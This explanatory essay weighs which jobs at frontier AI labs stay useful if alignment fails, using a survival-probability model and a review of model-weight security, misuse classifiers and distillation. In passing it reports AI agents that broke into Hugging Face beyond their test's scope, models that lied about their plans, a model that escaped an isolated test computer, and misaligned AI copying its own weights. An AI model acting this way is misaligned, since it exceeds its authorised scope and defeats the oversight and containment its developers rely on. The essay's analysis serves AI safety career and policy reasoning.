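# Which jobs at frontier AI labs are worth doing if alignment fails?

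## What are these jobs, and why ask about them separately from alignment research?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. To train a model, developers have computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, by trial and error until the model does well on the tasks they set. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Labs mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. Sales and investment pay for the next round of training, which usually uses more computing power and data.

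The leading labs are all trying to build highly powerful, general AI, and competition gives them reason to hurry, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A still more capable AI, far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would be a superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are.

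### Why some people expect alignment to fail

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, summarizes the worry in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (Cold Takes). Trial-and-error training rewards whatever the graders believe is right. Where they are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers, so they can unintentionally train a model to deceive them. Karnofsky thinks a powerful enough model trained this way would probably end up aiming for particular outcomes, as a chess program aims for checkmate, and that these would differ from the ones its developers intended.

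Testing might not catch this, because a capable system that behaves well is hard to tell apart from one that hides its bad behaviour. A system might also behave well while people have power over it but act differently once it has power over them, and nobody can run a clean trial of that. Karnofsky adds that weaker models may not be able to deceive and manipulate people in the ways researchers need to study, and that a method that works on human-level AI could fail on AI far beyond that level. Meanwhile, the companies are racing each other and the warning signs are ambiguous.

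These are all arguments about systems that did not exist when Karnofsky wrote, and he does not conclude that alignment will fail. He lists three hopes: reading a model's internals directly, limiting what it knows or plans for, and using AI systems to check one another. An alignment pessimist is someone who thinks these or any other methods are unlikely to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. A pessimist can still hope for a halt, meaning an enforced stop to building superintelligence until it can be done safely.

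### What the pessimist's view does to the usual reason for joining

People who worry about AI but join a lab often do so to work on alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, the advantages of doing this work inside a lab include stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure and better collaborators than an outsider is likely to have.

These advantages matter much less if the problem can't be solved in the time left, because one more well-equipped researcher would barely change that. The side effects of the research don't shrink in the same way. For example, many researchers regard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, as an alignment technique. It also made models more useful, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field. The organisation still guesses that a lot of alignment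 research reduces risk on balance, though it notes that people disagree sharply about which research does. Someone who expects alignment to fail has to discount most of the benefit but still count the speed-up as a harm.

A job at a lab can do harm by bringing superintelligence closer (acceleration) or by making the lab seem more trustworthy than its conduct warrants (legitimation). People worried about AI weigh these harms very differently. Joe Rogero advises them never to join a lab, while Joe Carlsmith has published an account of joining Anthropic.

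Labs also hire people for work whose main purpose is something other than making the model itself trustworthy. 80,000 Hours, which last revised its review substantially in August 2024, sorts the lab roles that it thinks can reduce catastrophic risk into four groups:

- technical safety research and engineering, which covers alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and threat modelling
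- some governance research and advocacy
- designing and carrying out company policies for releasing systems safely
- information security, for example protecting weights from theft

80,000 Hours regards most other jobs at these companies, from scaling up models to sales and human resources, as mainly accelerating AI development. In its job board entry *OpenAI*, it goes further and recommends almost no roles at that company. It is confident only in those on safety and security.

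The list is informed judgement, based on 80,000 Hours' survey of people it considers expert. The organisation discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder, Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. It did not write the list for readers who have given up on alignment, and the first group includes both alignment research and threat modelling, which might keep its value if alignment fails. For a pessimist, it makes more sense to sort the jobs into five kinds by what they guard against or try to change.

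### The five kinds of job

Job adverts are the best public record of what this work involves, with the obvious drawback that labs write them to attract applicants.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft by outsiders or insiders. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* runs experiments of about six months each, with stopping criteria fixed in advance. One project is to build a mock research environment under extreme isolation and physical security, then measure how it affects researchers' productivity. Another is to prototype a system in which even internal researchers use the model only through a controlled interface, with no access to the raw weights. In an ordinary week, the engineer might sit with the team that trains new models, try its normal workflow under the new restrictions, and record where it breaks. Anthropic wants applicants who are curious about what it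 would take to defend against a nation-state.

Anthropic also hires engineers for more familiar security work, such as monitoring for threats and investigating incidents, including outside attacks and insider threats. Non-binding plans from October 2024, still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe the kind of controls these engineers look after. Under the plans, an employee who needs the weights gets temporary access with the fewest possible permissions, and only after giving a justification, confirming with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

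Misuse prevention means stopping people from using a model to do serious harm, such as making weapons or attacking computer networks. Much of the work is building classifiers, models that scan requests and answers for signs of harm. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) creates artificial data to train these classifiers, automates attacks on the company's own defences, and looks for harm that shows up only across many exchanges, as in a coordinated hacking campaign. A classifier can block a harmless chemistry question or let a dangerous one through. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* measures both kinds of error, works out how they affect customers, and proposes changes.

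Some of this work needs specialists in weapons or crime more than programmers. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 open jobs at Anthropic for preventing misuse, including enforcement analyst roles covering chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. The company wants analysts who can think like someone trying to evade detection.

The labs say openly that this work also helps them release models. In *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, Google DeepMind says the goal is to "de-risk model launches". In *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, OpenAI calls mitigating such risks "paramount to OpenAI's ability to continue deploying models safely". A person who does the job well may therefore prevent an attack and also help the lab release a model, which is one reason to ask how much jobs outside research accelerate AI development.

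Dangerous-capability assessment means testing whether a model can do things that would allow a catastrophe, whether or not it tends to do them. The results inform a lab's safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required protections. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic wants its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* to build automated tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold in autonomous replication, hacking, or biological and chemical research, and to run thousands of variants of them.

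The skilled part is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance, for instance by connecting it to new tools. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. OpenAI also employs a threat modeller, who identifies and forecasts the risks that tests and safeguards should cover.

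Anthropic tells applicants for the testing job that their code "determines" whether models get released, but in the list of duties for the same job, it says engineers contribute to reports that "inform" the decision. The second description of the testers' power is probably more accurate, since a test result has no effect until someone with authority acts on it.

That authority belongs to internal governance, meaning the rules, committees and reporting channels through which a lab decides whether to train, use or release a model. Much of the work is coordination. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* tracks risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans and decision points for each launch, from early scoping until after release, and runs the incident-handling process. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* gathers information from across the company, checks whether teams are meeting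 their safety goals and following the policy, and helps propose revisions.

This work involves considerable paperwork. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic also runs channels through which employees can report suspected breaches or ask about them informally. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, the lapses it found included a round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic says openly that the ideal programme manager enjoys balancing the reduction of catastrophic risk against "staying on the frontier of AI development", so a pessimist who thinks the lab should leave the frontier would be taking a job premised on the lab staying there.

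The fifth kind is policy work, which involves dealing with people outside the company. OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* manages relationships with members of Congress and their staff, supports briefings and hearings, helps write policy documents and prepares the company's leaders to meet officials. OpenAI wants at least eight years' experience working with Republicans in the federal government. Anthropic has advertised a similar job working with House Democrats. The person hired would shape the company's policy positions as well as advocate for them.

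Policy work could appeal to a pessimist because a lab's own rules bind only that lab. Anthropic argues that industry alone should not govern AI and that only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. 80,000 Hours credits lab governance staff with useful contributions, including to a US executive order on safe AI, but warns of a conflict of interest, since companies are shaping the rules for themselves and their competitors. For another outreach job, OpenAI lists creating "concrete proof points that can strengthen public trust" among the aims. This is harmless if the lab deserves the trust, but otherwise the employee's task comes very close to the definition of legitimation cost.

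| Kind of job | Nearest group in the 80,000 Hours list | Advertised salaries (US dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight security | Information security | Anthropic: 405,000–485,000 |
| Misuse prevention | No group of its own | Anthropic: 350,000–500,000; OpenAI: 347,000–400,000 |
| Dangerous-capability assessment | Technical safety research, under threat modelling | Anthropic: 280,000–425,000 |
| Internal governance | Company policies for safe release | Anthropic: 190,000–285,000; OpenAI: 162,000–240,000 |
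| Policy | Governance research and advocacy | OpenAI: 252,000–280,000 |

The salaries don't show how much risk a job reduces. But they matter to someone whose reasons for staying depend on how the lab behaves because, according to 80,000 Hours, high pay keeps some people at these companies longer than they think is right.

Real jobs don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. OpenAI's Preparedness team does three of the five kinds of work: it measures capabilities, builds safeguards against misuse and maintains the company's safety framework. It is also responsible for alignment tools. The team behind Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* does technical research from inside the company's policy organisation. Candidates therefore need to check the actual tasks, and to keep checking as they go through the application process, because 80,000 Hours has heard of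 companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for different ones.

So for each kind of job, we need to know whether it would still be beneficial if nobody solves alignment before superintelligence arrives, and whether it does less harm than alignment research by speeding up AI development and lending legitimacy to the labs.

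## What would make a job worth doing if alignment fails?

People who expect alignment to fail mean different things by that, and a job can be worth doing on one view and close to pointless on another. Some think nobody could ever solve alignment. Others think people could solve it with enough time, but that somebody will build superintelligence first. A milder view is that developers will partly solve it, so that AI systems keep doing things nobody intended but never take over.

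### Impossible, too late, or only partly solved

A small academic literature addresses the claim that alignment is impossible. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee that an AI system will stay aligned across the open-ended range of situations it meets in use. He draws on results about how hard it is to check software. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

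*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. If alignment is a property of this kind, and the AI is general enough to run any program, then no procedure can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

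*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that alignment is a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every safety rule, but that making the resulting system safe would require examples that only a complete list of rules could supply.

These arguments are mostly about whether anyone can prove that a system is aligned. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too, yet programmers still write programs that work, and sometimes prove that a particular program does. Großmann accepts that his results describe the worst case and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. So the literature supports the claim that nobody can be sure a superintelligence is aligned much better than it supports the stronger claim that nobody can build an aligned one. Anyone who accepts the stronger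 claim also has to accept that a halt would need to be permanent.

The best-known case for "too late" is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) edition of *AGI Ruin*, an essay that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in June 2022. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But researchers don't have that textbook, and they can't work out its contents by trial and error, because a serious enough mistake with a dangerous enough system kills everyone. He would settle for an AI that could carry out one hugely powerful task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, but he thinks the field isn't on course for even that.

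Yudkowsky's time limit comes from the spread of chips and know-how. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks that if all the big companies held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. This is a judgement with rough numbers, but it sets a demanding standard for what would count as a halt.

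Partial failure is the easiest to picture because it is already happening. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Großmann reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, called this a "misalignment incident". One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. 80,000 Hours' 2026 careers guide *AI security* gives more examples, including models that lied to people about their plans and Anthropic's Mythos, which escaped from an isolated test computer during its training.

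If failure never gets worse than this, it is fairly easy to say which jobs are worth taking. Security, monitoring and misuse prevention would be useful at an AI lab for the same reasons that safety work is useful at a chemical plant. But people who expect the worse kinds of failure also expect incidents like these along the way, so we can't tell from the incidents alone which kind we are heading for.

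### What is left for a job to do

An alignment pessimist expects one of the two worse failures. On either view, superintelligence is a catastrophe, and it hardly matters who builds it. This rules out many of the usual reasons for taking a job. For instance, if nobody can control superintelligence, then wanting a democracy to control it rather than a dictatorship is no reason to protect a lab's weights.

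If alignment fails, a job can still do good by making a halt more likely, delaying superintelligence, or preventing harm that would happen before superintelligence arrives. Anything else the job achieves matters only if it leads to one of these. For example, a test that reveals a dangerous capability is worth something to a pessimist if it persuades people to stop or slow down, or if it leads the lab to block an attack in the meantime.

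The value of delay depends on whether people could eventually solve alignment. If they could, an extra year gives researchers more time to do it. If they never could, research won't solve it, but an extra year still gives everyone another year of life and governments another year in which they might agree to a halt.

Most pessimists would allow some small chance that researchers succeed in time, so a job can also have value by helping that success make a difference. Security is the natural candidate, but the case for it is weaker than it looks. The argument is that stealing weights seems bad whether or not the model is aligned, so a pessimist can protect them with a clear conscience. A simple model shows why this argument is weak.

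### Why security depends on alignment

Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *a* the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, and *s* the chance that the weights of the critical models stay secure. Suppose that humanity survives if there is a halt. If there is no halt, suppose that it survives only if researchers solve alignment and the weights stay secure. Treating these as independent, the chance of survival is

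P = h + (1 − h) · a · s

The first term is the chance of a halt. The second is the chance that there is no halt, the model is aligned, and nobody steals it. Alignment alone is not enough because a thief could retrain an aligned model to do something terrible, or use it to build a stronger one without any of the original lab's precautions. And if the model is not aligned, preventing theft does not make it safe.

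This example uses invented numbers only to illustrate the structure, with *h* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.30. An optimist who thinks *a* = 0.5 puts the chance of survival at 23.5%, while a pessimist who thinks *a* = 0.05 puts it at 11.35%. The table lists how much various changes would move each person's estimate, in percentage points.

| Change | Optimist (a = 0.5) | Pessimist (a = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
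| Security rises: s from 0.30 to 0.40 | +4.5 | +0.45 |
| A halt becomes likelier: h from 0.10 to 0.11 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Alignment becomes likelier: a rises by 0.01 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| s rises to 0.40, but h falls to 0.095 | +4.1 | −0.04 |
| s rises to 0.40, and h rises to 0.105 | +4.9 | +0.94 |

The same improvement in security is worth ten times as much to the optimist, because security only helps when researchers have solved alignment, and the optimist thinks this is ten times as likely. If alignment were impossible, *a* would be zero, P would equal *h*, and security would add nothing by this route.

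A halt, by contrast, only makes a difference in cases that would otherwise have gone wrong, and the pessimist thinks there are more of those. So the pessimist should value an extra percentage point of *h* slightly more than the optimist does.

In the alignment row, a one-point rise in *a* is worth the same to both people, even though the pessimist thinks *a* is lower. So a pessimist who objects to alignment research has to argue that a researcher's work hardly moves *a*.

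Ten points of security are worth about five points of *h* to the optimist but less than half a point to the pessimist, so even a small side effect could reverse the pessimist's verdict on security. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests one such effect: better security might encourage racing, since a winner whose weights nobody can steal keeps the lead. If the ten-point improvement in security lowered *h* from 10% to 9.5%, the pessimist's chance of survival would fall from 11.35% to 11.31%, while the optimist's would still rise to 27.6%. *h* could fall to about 4.4% before the change left the optimist worse off.

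The side effect could also be good. 80,000 Hours argues that a treaty or a negotiated pause is very hard to establish if nobody can secure and independently verify the computers and models involved, because the parties can't confirm what the others are building and running. If better security raised *h* by half a point instead of lowering it, the pessimist's gain would roughly double. But this argument is mainly about verification, such as tracking chips and proving what a training run was for, and the organisations 80,000 Hours names for that work are think tanks and other bodies outside the labs. An engineer who protects one company's weights from theft contributes less directly to verification.

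Security work can still be valuable to a pessimist. With a world population of about eight billion, 0.45 percentage points is an expected 36 million lives. A ten-point improvement would take a large programme, and one engineer would contribute only a small part of it, but that part could still mean many lives. However, the pessimist can't assume that security keeps its full value when alignment fails, or ignore how it affects the chance of a halt.

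### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out time, and delay is one of the main things a pessimist wants. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that sharply tightens its security alone will slow its own research and product releases. For example, if fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the project. Brundage presents this as a drawback, but to a pessimist it could be a benefit. However, the company's competitors would carry on, so the slowdown might delay superintelligence by no more than the company's lead over the next one, and not at all if the company isn't in the lead.

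The model also assumes that an aligned AI stops being safe once someone steals it. Some kinds of alignment might survive theft, because the thief couldn't remove them or wouldn't want to. If all kinds did, survival without a halt would depend only on *a*, and security would add nothing for the optimist either.

A single number for security also leaves out the fact that a theft matters less if the thief could soon get something just as dangerous elsewhere. The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Even perfect security at one lab wouldn't stop another developer from publishing a dangerous model, or a rival from reaching superintelligence on its own.

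A misaligned AI could also steal its own weights by copying them to other locations, which 80,000 Hours lists among the ways such a system could gain power. The model treats *a* and *s* as independent, but a misaligned AI is itself a threat to security. The formula also misses some of the value of security, because controls that stop a misaligned but fairly weak system from escaping could prevent real harm and gain some time. A pessimist shouldn't expect those controls to contain a superintelligence. MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable system with even a modest channel to the outside world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power, and mere contact with the people who read its output might be enough.

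Finally, the formula may overstate the optimist's case. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still produce terrible results together, through competition or the way institutions respond to them. If he is right, solving alignment and securing the weights would not be enough for survival, and both would be less valuable relative to a halt.

### If critical models leak, does anything else matter?

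People who work on AI risk have informally debated a much stronger claim for security, that almost nothing else matters if the leading lab can't stop its critical models from leaking to people who will use them carelessly. The reasoning is that many safety measures, such as monitoring the model, limiting its access to other systems and blocking dangerous requests, only work while the lab is running it. A thief can run the model without these measures, and can undo the training that makes it refuse to help with weapons. Making a model that is safe even if stolen is therefore much harder than making one that is safe to deploy.

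In the formula, this claim describes the case where *s* is close to zero, which makes the product of *a* and *s* close to zero however well the alignment research has gone. But the product is also close to zero when *a* is, however good the security is. One reply to the claim makes the general point that several problems may each be enough for doom, in which case each of them matters a great deal unless somebody finds a fundamental solution to all of them at once. The inability to steer a superintelligence is one such problem, so a pessimist can agree that leaks would be disastrous and still deny that preventing them would save anyone.

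Other replies dispute the claim even for an optimist. Careful developers might start with most of the world's computing power. If safety precautions put them at little disadvantage, and attacking isn't much easier than defending, they might keep most of the power even with stolen and badly behaved AIs around. Another objection is that the companies likely to lead are already scaling up about as fast as they can, so adding a reckless competitor doesn't change the odds much. Leaks might also hurt the labs' profits and so discourage investment in AI. That depends on who steals the weights, since a government would probably keep them to itself rather than publish them.

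All of this is opinion, and several of the people who made these objections still favour work on security. At least one thinks it is plausibly the most important thing to work on at the margin. But the original claim has the same gap as the case for alignment research, because the product of *a* and *s* doesn't account for a halt, which would mean humanity didn't have to get either of them right.

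### Security at an irresponsible company

In its review of jobs at frontier labs, 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, while the value of communications work depends heavily on the company being responsible. This distinction seems useful to someone who expects alignment to fail. It also makes sense, because communications work makes the company more successful, which is good only if the company is responsible. A security engineer keeps thieves from getting the model weights, which is probably good for the world even if the company itself can't be trusted with them.

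But this is independence from the company's conduct, not from alignment. A lab could have perfect security and excellent leaders who publish their test results, treat whistleblowers well and never cut corners. If they nevertheless built a superintelligence that they didn't know how to align, the pessimist would expect everyone to die, and the security would have made no difference. Protecting a badly run lab's weights, however, could matter enormously in a world where reliable alignment methods exist and even careless companies use them.

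The value of security work is only partly independent of a company's conduct. An irresponsible company is more likely to skip safety work, which lowers *a*, the chance that its own models are aligned. In the formula, the benefit of a small improvement in *s* is proportional to (1 − *h*) · *a*, so a lower *a* makes the benefit smaller but not negative. The guess that security does some good at any company could therefore still be right. But if better security lowers the chance of a halt, it is unclear whether the overall effect is positive.

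People often confuse whether a job's value depends on alignment with whether its success does. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that protecting weights, unlike alignment, doesn't require any new fundamental science. He considered it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. If he is right, a security team could succeed even if alignment researchers made no progress. That is a real attraction for someone who doesn't want to spend years on a problem they consider hopeless, but it doesn't address the pessimist's doubt about how much the success would be worth.

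### Does harm prevented before a catastrophe count?

Suppose that a job at a lab prevents an attack that would have killed a million people, and that five years later a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, including the people the job saved. The job still did some good, because each of those people got five more years. Preventing injury, grief or a long blackout is also good for the people it spares, whatever happens afterwards, just as it is good to treat pain in patients who have a year to live.

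Still, the catastrophe does reduce the value of saving lives. If the victims of the attack would have had forty years ahead of them without the catastrophe, saving them gives them only five, an eighth as much. A pessimist who isn't certain of catastrophe should put the value somewhat higher. With the 11.35% chance of survival from the example, each person saved can expect about nine more years, about half of which come from the chance that things turn out well. So a pessimist might value this work at roughly a fifth of what an ordinary person would. Saving a million lives would still be an extraordinary career achievement at a fifth of the usual value.

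The choice is harder if the same job also affects when superintelligence arrives. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, delaying it by one day gives them about 22 million years of life in total. Saving a million people five years before the end gives them five million years. By this arithmetic, a job that prevented the attack but brought superintelligence forward by one day would do more harm than good, at least if catastrophe is certain. Many people would refuse to add up days across billions of lives, and think that saving a person from violent death matters more than giving everyone a slightly longer wait. Nobody can measure whether one employee moves the date by a day or a minute. But a pessimist who accepts even a weaker version of this arithmetic has to seriously consider whether jobs that look purely protective also speed up superintelligence.

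Early harm might also change the chance of a halt. A disaster could frighten governments into stopping AI development, or it could destroy the international cooperation a halt would need. If fright were the more likely result, a ruthless pessimist might conclude that it is better to let the attack happen. That would mean letting a million people die because of a guess about how politicians would react, and the guess could easily be wrong.

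## Is protecting model weights useful to someone who expects alignment to fail?

In the survival formula, better security adds little to a pessimist's estimate of survival odds unless it also makes a halt more likely. Whether it does depends on which thieves a lab can keep out, what they could copy instead of the weights, and how governments and companies would behave if they believed the weights were safe from theft.

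### How thieves could take a model, and what stops them

A trained model is a large file, and copying it costs far less than making it. The nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with either file would need only computers to run it on and a description of the model's structure, which they might be able to work out from the file. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

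RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs, for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 methods of attack in nine categories, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Picking AI's Brain*. The methods range from simple tricks played on staff to a military takeover. One category is running unauthorised code on the lab's computers through a known flaw that the lab hasn't fixed or one that only the attacker knows about. Another is logging in with an employee's stolen credentials.

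Frontier models are easier to protect because they take up terabytes, and a lab can cap how fast data leaves its data centre. For example, a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy out through a connection limited to one megabyte per second, yet that connection could still carry about 300 replies of 500 words every second. Most employees need only a model's answers, so a lab can give them a controlled interface, of the kind Anthropic's security engineers prototype, rather than access to the weights.

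In 2024, RAND urged labs to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access, guard against disloyal employees, and hire outsiders to test their defenses with realistic attacks. It thought labs could do most of this within about a year but hadn't yet done it thoroughly. It also recommended a harder measure, confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. When Brundage wrote about it in early 2025, the available versions didn't work for models as large as the ones labs sell.

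RAND sorts defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker they should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The best of those agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

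The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top security level into detailed requirements, describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model from these attackers if it interacts with the internet, and that developing the missing measures might take five years. The experts disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the strongest agencies.

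### Where the labs stand

The labs don't announce their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, a determined government could probably still steal a frontier model.

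Some other evidence is about how labs treat their own promises. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put in place its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models. About a week earlier, it had changed its policy so that the protections no longer had to withstand theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the company had weakened the requirement at the last minute to meet it, and that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this access.

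Zvi reports in *AI #192* that people testing Anthropic's defences got into its workplace messaging system, Slack, in October 2026 through flaws in other companies' products. Labs don't keep their weights in Slack, but the breach shows that a lab's security depends on software the lab doesn't control.

More encouragingly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company cut its training systems off from the live internet and had its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI did this to contain its own models after the Hugging Face attack, but isolation also makes it harder for a thief to get in or to send terabytes of data out. RAND had recommended isolated networks for training. The models OpenAI sells still have to be online.

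On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about their defences and requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. Khanna warned that theft by a hostile group outside government could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead, Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

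Alper added that there are few known cases of stolen weights. RAND had counted one, arguably two, leaks of leading models, based on news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. The facts can also emerge slowly, as they did at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and is not a frontier lab. When the company disclosed a break-in in early October 2026, it said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. Investigators later found that the intruders had in some cases reached partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data,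 billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first attack to criminals who were after money. SL3 security should usually stop such attackers.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. Labs do this legitimately with their own models, for example to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run, but a competitor can do it with an ordinary customer account.

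In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around regional bans, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

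The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Some details in the agencies' account look wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early that year. The general accusation could still be true, but the dates are a reason not to rely on the details. Before the warning, Brundage hadn't seen conclusive evidence that DeepSeek distilled R1 from an OpenAI model, and noted that R1 was in any case weaker than OpenAI's best model.

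Distillation can also undo the effect of keeping weights private. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot says Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the agencies are right, anyone can now download some of a closed model's capabilities.

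Labs can make distillation harder by looking for accounts that run nonstop, varying the model's reasoning so that it is less useful for training, or quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But new ways to copy models keep appearing. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

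Thieves may also want a lab's research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of ideas could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. A cap on network traffic can't stop an engineer from giving away an idea in conversation. The experts consulted for the paper thought that attacks through people were highly feasible even for weak attackers.

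Weight security protects only part of a lab's lead. It probably matters most for models that the lab uses internally and doesn't sell. Outsiders can't query these models, so they can't easily distil them. A lab could have such a model in the last months before superintelligence, when someone who expects alignment to fail would most want to keep it from spreading.

### What a pessimist could gain

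Much of the public case for security is about winning the AI race. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that a lab that can't protect its weights is building general AI for the Chinese Communist Party. A pessimist instead needs reasons to think that security would help delay or halt AI development, and there are three plausible ones.

The simplest reason to protect weights is that theft increases the number of groups that could build superintelligence. Suppose that each group with a sufficiently advanced model has a 10% chance every year of building superintelligence, whatever the others do. With two such groups, there is an 81% chance that neither does so in a given year. With six, the chance that none does is 53%. A halt would also require all six groups to agree, and perhaps others that nobody knew had the model.

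Protecting weights helps only until the groups that would have stolen them can train a comparable model themselves, which Yudkowsky estimates would take about two years. It may help for much longer if the thieves are criminals who could never train such a model.

Security also lets a leading lab or country pause without falling behind. A leader that is six months ahead can spend up to six months negotiating or checking for danger, but it loses that lead if a rival steals the model. Brundage thought in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a single lab wouldn't have long to pause. The leader also has to want to pause. If a company used the time to build an even stronger model instead, the security engineer's work would have hastened the outcome the engineer feared.

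The most attractive reason, in my judgement of the arguments a pessimist might make, concerns what happens after a halt.

Governments could agree to stop developing more powerful AI when several labs already have models just short of superintelligence. Anyone who stole the weights of one of these models could secretly continue developing it. If nobody can steal the weights, an agreement is more useful, and governments may be more willing to sign it.

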